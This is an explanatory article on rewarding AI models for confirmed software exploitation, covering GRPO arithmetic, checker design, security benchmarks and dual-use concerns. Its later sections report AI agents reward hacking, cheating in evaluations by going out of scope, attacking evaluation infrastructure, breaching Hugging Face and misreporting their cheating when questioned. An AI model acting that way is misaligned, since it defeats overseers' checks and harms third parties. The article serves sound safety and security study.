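# Confirmed exploitation as a training signal for defensive AI, and its dual-use hazards

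## Why a defender would be rewarded for breaking software

In AI training, confirmed exploitation means that an automated check has run a piece of software and observed that a model's attempt broke it. The attempt may only trigger a flaw, or it may go as far as taking control of the computer. Researchers reward these successes when they train and compare models for defensive work, which involves finding security flaws so that maintainers can repair them before anyone abuses them. The method combines software testing with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Much of the disagreement about the method arises because it also rewards a skill that attackers want.

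### Basic terms

A conference might use a program to print name badges at the door. Visitors type in their names, and the program prints a badge marked "guest" or "staff"; a staff badge opens the storeroom. The programmer set aside memory for forty letters but forgot to make the program reject longer names. The extra letters of a longer name overwrite the next stretch of memory, where the program keeps the word that decides which badge to print. That oversight is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids.

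A visitor types in a very long name, and the program crashes. The name is a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw, whether or not anyone gains from it. If a thief found a name that made the machine print a staff badge, that name would be an *exploit*, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something. The *patch* is the change to the code that removes the vulnerability, in this case a check on the length of names. The flaw is a *zero-day* until the program's maintainers learn of it.

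The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for automatic defenders, used the terms in much this way. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, a competing system scored for discovery by submitting an input that triggered a vulnerability, and for repair by submitting a code change. The crash and the staff badge are very different results, though. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, stresses that a crash demonstrates a fault but not control of the target or access to its data. "Confirmed exploitation" covers both cases, so it is worth asking each time how far the attempt went.

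### The defender's work

Someone who defends software has to find flaws, confirm that they are real, rank them by the harm they could do, and repair them. This work is unusually easy to observe at curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it in public. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handles a privately reported flaw that may become a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A team of seven assesses each report, which takes hours to several days. They dismiss most reports and move plain bugs to the public tracker. For the few that remain, they work with the reporter to determine what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, set a severity from low to critical, and write a first patch.

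An AI system can be better at finding flaws than at ranking or repairing them, as one delivery in November 2026 shows. OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code with its models, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with reproducers, which are inputs or small programs that make a failure happen again. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the weakness it described. The system therefore identified real defects in 41 of the 45 reports but ranked them badly, even allowing for curl's recently tightened definition of a vulnerability. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a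 person had to work out the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later.

Ranking matters because the curl team handles vulnerabilities differently depending on their severity. Since late October 2026, it has handled low and medium vulnerabilities in public and kept only high and critical ones private, under a policy Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity.

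Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe such reports as easy to generate but hard to process, with each issue taking someone hours to days. One example from the worst period blamed a function that did not exist and described a crash and a debugging session that never happened. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that curl ended its bug bounty, a scheme of cash rewards for reports, in January 2026, after the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities had dropped below 5%. By April the share was back at around 16%. According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), written that October, invented reports have practically disappeared and good reproducers are common. The remaining problems are the volume, which reached about ten new reports a day during one stretch of October, and reporters' habit of calling bugs vulnerabilities.

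A model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a vulnerability is real. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the model had confirmed by rereading the source code. Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

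Running the program is a stricter test, and some evidence suggests it is worth the effort. Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 security and other bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Among the reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, those whose submitters had used AI to reproduce and test the failure had 2.25 times the odds of being judged valid, after adjustment for the project, the quarter and several other factors. Using AI to write the report made no measurable difference. This is a correlation, and people who reproduce a failure may simply be more careful. A reproducer also proves nothing until someone runs it. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of the rest.

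### How the reward trains a model

A test that a computer can repeat thousands of times without help is just as useful for training a model as it is for maintaining software. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The score is a *verifiable reward* when it comes from a fixed check rather than the opinion of a person or another model. In security work, the model usually acts as an *agent*, working in steps with tools such as a command line. An automatic test called a *checker* then looks for a crash, a stolen secret or other evidence of success, and returns 1 or 0. Brumley prefers such checks to using a model as the judge because models readily claim to have hacked something when they have not. Checkers have weaknesses too, and a model can earn the score without doing the task, which is called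 *reward hacking*. Laboratories already train models this way. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, trained by constructing inputs that trigger a given flaw.

A bare 1 or 0 does not tell the training software whether an attempt was good by that model's standards. One widely used answer is to compare the attempts with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an *advantage*:

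advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts to crash the badge program and 4 succeed. The mean score is 4/16 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (4 × 0.5625 + 12 × 0.0625) / 16 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. A success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

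The training software then makes the steps of the four successful attempts more probable and the steps of the twelve failures less probable. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, including mistakes, so it takes many groups to distinguish the steps that matter from the rest. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. A single success among 16 attempts would get +3.87, while each of 15 successes would get only +0.26.

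If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which trainers count as zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for scores of 1 and 0, the standard deviation measures how much the model learns from a group. With *k* successes in *G* attempts, the adjustment equals the standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, multiplied by the contrast between the successful and the failed attempts. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example. It peaks at 0.5 for an even split and is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed.

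This problem is worst for hard tasks. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, Bay and Yearick's formula for the chance that a group of *G* attempts will all succeed or all fail is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a flaw that an agent triggers once in a hundred tries, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain no success. Trainers can discard such groups and draw new ones until a batch is full, as *DAPO* (2025) proposed. The discarded attempts still use computing time, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, and a security agent may take dozens of steps in each. In practice, a model therefore learns from software that it breaks in some attempts but not in others. For this reason, Brumley wants a curriculum that moves from toy programs to hardened ones, and from triggering a flaw to running the attacker's own code on the target.

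### Proving a flaw present and proving it absent

If one long name crashes the badge program, the program has a flaw, even if a million other names print correctly. Without that crash, the million correct names still wouldn't show that the program is sound. Dijkstra (1970) made the classic statement of this in *Notes on Structured Programming*, writing that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testing can show the absence of bugs when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. That is hopeless for large programs, and Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has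 to draw on how the program is built as well as on how it behaves.

In 2026 the maintainers of curl saw again that scanners can find nothing in code that still has vulnerabilities. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, a scanner from OpenAI, showed an empty list. The security company Aisle then ran its own system on curl and sent in 29 reports, and within days the maintainers had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, which is an advertisement for Aisle, but the curl maintainers judged the reports themselves. The curl release of 14 October fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, including one that Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, thought significant enough to bring the release date forward.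 Three weeks later Anthropic's 45 reports arrived, with five further vulnerabilities among them.

This asymmetry limits what a designer can reward. A single run can verify that an agent broke a program, but no finite number of runs can verify that the program is safe, except in small cases where a tester can try everything. Outside those cases, a checker that works by running the program cannot soundly award a 1 for safety. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, because the software may be sound or the agent may have missed the flaw. Trainers avoid this ambiguity by choosing targets in which they have already reproduced at least one flaw, as Brumley describes, so that a 0 can only mean a miss. A maintainer looking at live code can't be sure there is a flaw to find. Patches are hard to verify for the same reason. If the old proof of vulnerability still crashes the repaired program, the patch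 has failed, but if the crash has gone, some other input may still reach the flaw. Breaking software is therefore the natural defensive task to reward, because a machine can confirm it more firmly than anything else a defender does.

### Dual use

Attackers also break software, so security researchers call the skill *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and attack. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on *capture-the-flag challenges*. A player solves these exercises by obtaining a *flag*, a secret string that by design only someone who has broken into the target can read. The paper accurately presents the work as both defensive and offensive. Its introduction cites the defender's need to identify and repair vulnerabilities in time, and two pages later it describes the training material as "offensive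 cybersecurity tasks".

There is a good case for building the skill anyway. After the Mythos scan, Stenberg argued that projects that don't use AI analysers give attackers time to find and exploit flaws the maintainers have missed. Dijkstra's point strengthens the argument, since defenders can never be sure they have found every flaw, and an attacker may need only one.

It is less clear whether defence needs the whole skill. The badge program's maintainer can repair it with the name that crashes it and doesn't need the name that prints a staff badge. But to rank flaws, a maintainer has to know how much harm each could do, and a crash is little help with that. For example, curl's 36 ordinary bugs arrived in a delivery full of reproducers. A working exploit would be much more informative, and *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on web applications, treats a demonstration that the exploit succeeds under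 the application's own conditions as the strongest evidence. But such a demonstration is also ready to use in an attack. When Brumley's team released an exploitation benchmark, they withheld the transcripts of Mythos's attempts, partly because of a confidentiality agreement and partly because the transcripts contained unpublished working exploits. Brumley left open what the rule for disclosing them should be.

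Anyone who designs a reward for breaking software has to decide whether to reward a model only for causing a crash or also for using the flaw to gain staff-level access. Stopping at the crash protects the public only if learning to cause crashes does not also teach the model to gain that access.

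## How success is checked, and how the check is cheated

Training strengthens whatever the checker accepts, so a designer decides how far a rewarded attack must go by choosing the checker. This choice can greatly change the measured result, even with the same agents and software. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) set agents 100 tasks based on real vulnerabilities and scored each task twice, once for an input that triggered the flaw and once for a flag obtained from a separate running copy of the program. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, and Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in similar numbers of tasks (88 and 85), but Codex obtained more than three times as many flags (20 and 6). Kimi K3 triggered the flaw in 64 tasks and obtained no flags.

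A checker can accept an attempt that did not do the task, or reject one that did. Whether its verdict is wrong depends on the task. An input that crashes the badge program through an unrelated flaw succeeds if the task was to find any vulnerability, but not if it was to reproduce the long-name vulnerability. The table compares five kinds of checker for tasks that concern a particular flaw.

| Checker | What it observes | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
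|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report | A memory error or similar fault during a run | A different flaw | A flaw outside the sanitizer's classes, such as an error of logic |
| Crash before the patch but not after it | A fault that disappears in the patched version | A different flaw that other changes happened to remove | A correct input, if the patch is incomplete |
| Match to the recorded flaw | The type and location of the fault | A different flaw of the same type in the same place | The right flaw, if it surfaces somewhere else |
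| Captured flag | Possession of the secret | A flag from a different flaw, or from no attack at all | A serious breach that stops short of the flag |
| Language model as judge | The record of the attempt | An unrelated exploit that looks relevant | A success that the model overlooks or misreads |

### Checks that look for a crash

A name of forty-one letters might corrupt one letter of the word "guest" in the badge program's memory without crashing anything, and a checker that only watched for crashes would miss it. A *sanitizer* is a tool built into a test copy of a program that reports memory errors as they happen. It would stop the run at the forty-first letter and print the error's type and location in the code. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used sanitizer reports to build *CyberGym*, a large benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. They point out that memory errors make up more than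 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

Sanitizers can miss vulnerabilities that don't involve memory errors. If the badge program printed a staff badge for anyone who typed "staff" after their name, anyone could enter the storeroom, but a sanitizer would have no memory error to report. CyberGym leaves out such logic flaws, along with weaknesses in cryptography. Sanitizers also cannot show how much harm a flaw could do, because they end the run at the first error. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) therefore had to rebuild the ordinary programs in *ExploitGym* without sanitizers to test whether agents could turn flaws into working exploits.

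A sanitizer report is also weak evidence that an agent has found the flaw it was asked about. Complex C and C++ programs have dozens of places where an input can cause a crash, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, therefore runs each input on the code from before and after the patch. The agent receives a short description of the vulnerability and the pre-patch code, and its input succeeds if it causes a sanitizer error in the old version but not in the patched one. This assumes that if the patch prevents a crash, the crash came from the flaw the patch was written to fix.

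Some of the most valuable inputs failed this check. Over all the runs, 759 inputs counted as failures because they also crashed the patched version. Wang and colleagues tried them on the latest version of each program, where 35 still caused a crash, and traced those 35 to nine zero-days. They also found 18 cases in which an agent had reproduced the right flaw but the official patch had not fully removed it. For those cases, they replaced the benchmark's patched version with the first later version that had a complete fix, but they could correct only the incomplete patches that agents had happened to expose.

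Xiaomi's engineers needed a checker to give many thousands of verdicts during training, and they objected to the double run on two grounds. An incomplete patch makes it reject correct inputs, as CyberGym's own results show. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also flip a verdict, and this problem matters more the more the versions differ. CyberGym's designers searched for the exact change that removed each flaw, and their median patch alters seven lines in one file. CyberBinGym draws on CyberGym's collection and also runs inputs against both versions, but its median difference is 1,003 lines across about 30 files, so unrelated changes are more likely to flip a verdict. *MiMo-V2.6* also criticises CyberGym's task descriptions, which a language model wrote, as often too broad and sometimes wrong.

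Xiaomi's replacement accepts an input only if the agent's crash matches the sanitizer report on the recorded flaw in both the type of error and the function in the project's own code where the crash occurred. This check needs almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same report. The task description comes from the same record, so the agent knows which error it has to cause and where, and the task tests whether it can reproduce a flaw rather than discover one. Xiaomi also used the method to correct CyberGym's tasks before testing its own models on them, so its CyberGym scores are hard to compare with those of other developers.

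*MiMo-V2.6* gives no error rates for the matching rule, but the rule must make some mistakes, because two flaws can cause the same type of error in the same function, and a single flaw can surface in different functions depending on the input. Wang and colleagues also compared sanitizer reports to look for incomplete patches, but they treated a close match only as a reason for a person to inspect the case. For training, Xiaomi accepted some errors in order to have a fast and consistent rule.

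### What a flag proves

Unlike a crash, a flag shows how far an attack went. ExploitGym has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and must then run its own code with privileges it should not have. Each environment generates its own flag, so a model cannot recall the flag from its training data.

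Even so, Wang and colleagues treat a flag as necessary but not sufficient, because the agent may have captured it through a different flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, including 157 through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 120 through the intended flaw. When the researchers read the records of the other successes, they usually found that the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, the agent had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

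CyberBinGym counts such detours as successes. In four of its successful attempts, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak and exploited a different one. The two benchmarks score the same behaviour in opposite ways, and both can be right. A maintainer who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is needs ExploitGym's rule. If the question is whether an agent can break into a program at all, the detour is a success, and perhaps a more worrying one than exploiting the patched flaw.

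An agent's failure to capture a flag is harder to interpret than its failure to cause a crash. Trainers can confirm in advance that a program has a flaw to trigger, but not every ExploitGym task has a known exploit, and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. In CyberBinGym, at least one agent exploited the program in 22 of the 100 tasks. Claude got no further than a crash on 13 of those 22 and Kimi on 17, and these were real failures because the programs could be exploited. For the other 78 tasks, the results don't show whether the agents were too weak or the programs couldn't be exploited.

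### Models as judges, and partial credit

No simple test can establish which flaw an agent used, so ExploitGym uses language models as judges. The judge receives the full record of the attempt, the files the agent produced and a description of the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful attempts, of which the experts judged that 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58, while the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw in each of the other two.

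Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two people tossing coins would also agree about half the time. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The Claude judge answered "yes" 32 times and "no" 26 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (30 × 32 + 28 × 26) / 58² = 0.502. Its observed agreement with the experts was 56/58 = 0.966. Kappa is therefore 0.464 / 0.498, or 0.93.

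That is a very good result, but the remaining errors could affect the counts for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. For most models, both judges scored every success, and people settled the 6.1% of cases in which the judges disagreed. Anthropic ran the experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge scored their successes. Mythos's 157 successes therefore depend on a judge that wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the trial. A sample of 28 is too small to tell whether that count is noticeably inflated.

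Xiaomi rejected model judges for its security rewards because they can return different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. Results can also depend heavily on which models are used. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used one model to summarise the long log of each attempt and another to judge the summary. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.72 against human raters, close to the 0.78 between the raters themselves. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with the raters less than chance would predict, with kappas of −0.11 to −0.33. A poor summary can remove or distort the technical evidence before the judge sees it.

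Al-Kaswan and colleagues needed judges because they wanted to give partial credit. They used published solutions to divide each of ten capture-the-flag challenges into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or obtaining a first foothold. In their early tests, no agent captured the final flag in any challenge, so an all-or-nothing score would have given them all zero. With checkpoints, the ten models in the main experiment scored from 5% to 35%. The models were inexpensive and are now well behind the frontier, so the spread matters more here than the percentages.

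Partial credit would help in training for the same reason. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all score 0 gives no training signal, but a group whose attempts reach different numbers of checkpoints does. However, the score no longer confirms success, since an agent at 35% may never have broken into anything. An agent that finds an unexpected route may also miss checkpoints written for the usual one. Defining and judging the checkpoints also brings back the human or model opinion that a verifiable reward was meant to avoid.

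Xiaomi found a compromise for some of its ordinary coding tasks, in which a model grades the quality of each attempt but cannot rescue a failure. The reward is a product:

reward = test result (0 or 1) × solution score × behaviour score

An attempt that fails the tests gets zero reward, however good the work looks. Among attempts that pass, a careful solution gets a higher reward than a clumsy one. Because all failures get zero, this scheme doesn't help with hard tasks on which every attempt fails.

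### How a small error rate spoils the reward

Even an accurate checker can give a large share of its rewards to failures when success is rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts on difficult targets and succeeds in 50, and the checker accepts every success but also 2% of the failures. It then gives 69 rewards, 19 of them for failures.

- True successes: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Failures: 950
- Failures that the checker accepts: 950 × 0.02 = 19
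- Rewarded attempts: 50 + 19 = 69
- False share of the rewards: 19 / 69 = 0.275, or about 28%

The checker is right about 98% of failures, yet more than a quarter of the rewards go to attempts that failed, because there are so many failures for it to be wrong about. If *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of failures wrongly accepted and *r* the share of successes wrongly rejected, then

false share = *a*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*]

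With the same 2% error rate, 2% of rewards are false when half of all attempts succeed, but 66% are false when one in a hundred does. Wrongly rejecting true successes raises the false share further. If the checker in the example also rejected a fifth of the true successes, 19 of 59 rewards would be false, or about 32%.

GRPO treats a false success exactly like a real one. If a false success is the only rewarded attempt in a group of 16, it receives the full advantage of +3.87. Random checker errors mostly add noise, but if the model can reproduce an error by repeating the same steps, training will teach it to do so, and the 2% error rate will rise. At a 10% error rate, 95 of the 145 rewards in the example would be false.

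### How agents actually reach the flag

An agent can get the right flag in the wrong way, although a flag looks much safer than the previous check because a checker can hardly mistake a wrong secret for the right one. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four widely used collections. All the models used the same agent software, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

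The researchers used language models to reconstruct the agent's steps in each attempt from the log, and looked for the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. They counted the flag as backed by an executed attack if the exploit came first and the flag then came from the target. Models from two companies judged every attempt independently. Security researchers then rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of those that found a genuine success and 86.7% of those that found no demonstrated exploit.

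The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An executed attack backed 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the flag in its written reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. This is a legitimate way to solve some puzzles, for example in cryptography. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of those cases, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, while the agent recalled the answer or looked it up in only 17. In one of those 17, a Claude model could not reach the target, found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

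Milner and colleagues found that every model's score fell when they counted only flags backed by an executed attack. They report drops of 17.4% to 22.6%, which must be percentage points, because the loss as a share of all flags is 27.1%. The stricter count also changed the ranking of the models. The share of unsupported flags varied more between challenge collections than between models. It was 8.6% in CTFTiny and 31.0% in Cybench, so much of the problem lies in how people build the challenges. An agent that reads an exposed flag has not necessarily broken any rule, but its score still overstates its skill at breaking in.

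A flag does not show how it was obtained, and shortcuts for telling supported flags from unsupported ones did not work. A simple detector that looked only at the command that produced the flag raised an alarm on 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be honest analysis in one attempt and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it. Milner and colleagues see a particular risk in training sets such as CTF-Dojo, which select attempts by the flags they produced without checking how the attempts reached them.

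### Cheating in evaluations

Some agents go further and break the rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks in which they must find a flag by attacking a simulated system, within a stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Typical examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

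Every model that AISI examined attempted to cheat in some of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, each rate would have a margin of error of about two to three percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of each developer's training matter more.

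These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and are lower bounds. AISI searched the records with a language model, which it tuned to reduce false alarms and tested on known examples, but the model may have missed some cases. AISI also has people review the records behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. People would not have time to read every attempt in a training run that produces thousands at each step.

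Asking the models whether they cheated is not enough to detect it. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it shows why reward hacking is a special problem in this field. An agent learning to break into software is also learning skills it could use on the checker. Wijayadi and colleagues give this as a reason for isolating their test environment and auditing every flag by hand.

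In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym's exploit-writing tasks broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for out-of-bounds shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### How developers audit the reward

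Developers look for both kinds of checker error before training starts. For its coding tasks, Xiaomi has an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent then works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt against that, and compares its judgment with the reward. If an attempt earned the reward but looks wrong, the test may be too lax. If an attempt looks right but earned nothing, the test may be too strict, or something may have gone wrong in the run. For tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi also repeats the tests eight times to catch any that give different results on identical code.

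A checker can be accurate about honest attempts and still be easy to cheat, so Xiaomi looks for cheating separately. It runs another agent in the training environments with the sole aim of earning the reward illegitimately, closes the gaps the agent finds, and runs it again. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the first rounds uncovered many shortcuts the engineers had never seen in training, and that the rounds continued until the agent could find none. This does not prove that no shortcuts remain. The model in training may also become better at finding shortcuts than the agent that screened for them.

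For that reason, Xiaomi keeps checking during training. Engineers regularly audit records of the attempts, and on most coding tasks a model grader compares the attempts in a group and sets the reward to zero when it finds firm evidence of cheating. Xiaomi thus relies on a model's judgement to withdraw rewards, but not to grant them. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training runs of both models. Those attempts did little harm because they had lost their rewards. The 2% figure excludes cheating that the grader missed, which could still shape a model.

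## Models trained on confirmed exploits

Developers use confirmed successes to train models in two ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a teacher model attempts the tasks and a checker discards the failures. Training then makes a student model more likely to produce each step in the remaining records. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts the tasks itself and learns from both its failures and its successes.

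The damage a faulty checker does depends on the training method. During imitation, the checker never scores the student model's own attempts, so the student cannot discover ways to fool it. But the student can still copy a teacher model that found the flag without breaking in, the risk Milner and colleagues saw in CTF-Dojo.

### Imitating recorded successes

Zhuo and colleagues built CTF-Dojo from 658 capture-the-flag challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Two open-weight teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, had up to 40 steps per attempt. They solved 274 challenges, producing 1,006 records of successful attempts. The researchers kept at most two records per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, and trained on 486 records.

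The teachers achieved some of these successes with hints. For 150 challenges, the researchers found solutions that competitors had published, removed the flags and gave the teachers the rest. In a trial with six models, hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. The researchers deleted the hints from the records, so the student saw only the teachers' own steps.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, generated training data without running any challenge programs. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 acted out each of 6,188 published solutions to 4,610 challenges. One copy played a competitor who knew only the task. The other played the computer, inventing a plausible response to every command. This second copy had the published solution and the flag, and could give a small hint when the player was stuck. The researchers kept a session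 if the player ended with the right flag and another model judged that the session agreed with the published solution. This produced 9,464 training records.

Both projects trained the same Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges, which range from high-school to professional level. The table gives the share of challenges solved.

| Size of student | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 real records) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated records) |
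|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest CTF-Dojo student gained 9.9 percentage points, or about 103 solved challenges instead of 71. Of the 32 extra successes, 16 were on the high-school challenges, 11 were among the 192 university challenges, and 5 were among the 40 professional ones.

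Cyber-Zero outperformed CTF-Dojo at every model size, so a model can learn to solve real challenges by imitating sessions that never ran on a real computer. Confirmation on a running target is therefore not essential for imitation. It may still make each record more valuable, since CTF-Dojo came close with about a twentieth as many records. But the two training sets also differ in their challenges and in how the researchers produced the records, and a fair test would hold those constant. Cyber-Zero also had some indirect confirmation, because people who publish a solution have generally captured the flag themselves.

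That confirmation would be harder to use in reinforcement learning. A simulated computer would have to determine whether a new attack worked, even if no competitor had ever tried it. Because the simulator would itself be a model, the model being trained could learn to produce attacks that the simulator wrongly accepts instead of attacks that break the program.

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied imitation to a much larger model and to flaws in real software. They trained Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, on records of tasks that involved triggering known vulnerabilities, patching them, or answering questions about security. For the triggering tasks, they used the same before-and-after check as CyberGym. The resulting model, OpenAegis, triggered the intended flaw in 58.1% of CyberGym's tasks within an hour each, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5.

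The teacher, GLM 5.2, followed a written procedure for inspecting a program's code, exploring possible inputs and checking the evidence. It solved 46.5% of the CyberGym tasks in 15 minutes each with the procedure, compared with 43.3% in an hour each without it. OpenAegis did not receive the procedure during the tests, but had learned to follow it from the records.

The gain of 28.5 points may come partly from familiarity with similar tasks. CyberGym takes its tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source programs. Yang and colleagues drew training tasks from both, and from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The result therefore depends on how well they kept CyberGym's vulnerabilities, and closely related ones, out of the training set.

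In all three projects, the best student outperformed its teacher. DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.3% of the 323 challenges, and the largest students trained on its records solved slightly more. OpenAegis beat GLM 5.2 by more than eleven points. Imitation can produce a stronger model because the student learns only from the teacher's successes, including those that took the teacher several tries or a hint.

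### Early reinforcement learning on security challenges

Training by imitation remained common well into 2026. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (June 2026) studied how to train models to write exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities and listed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as future work. A few groups had tried this kind of reinforcement learning a year earlier, with mixed results.

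*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GRPO. An attempt earned 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. The researchers had to restrict training to easy challenges because the model earned the flag reward so rarely on hard ones that it stopped trying to solve them.

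The GRPO formula suggests why the small rewards could not make up for this. If none of eight attempts finds the flag but four contain a valid tool request, those four score 0.2 and the others score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if four attempts had found the flag and scored 1 while the others scored 0. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a group in which every attempt fails can reinforce valid tool requests as strongly as a successful group reinforces finding the flag.

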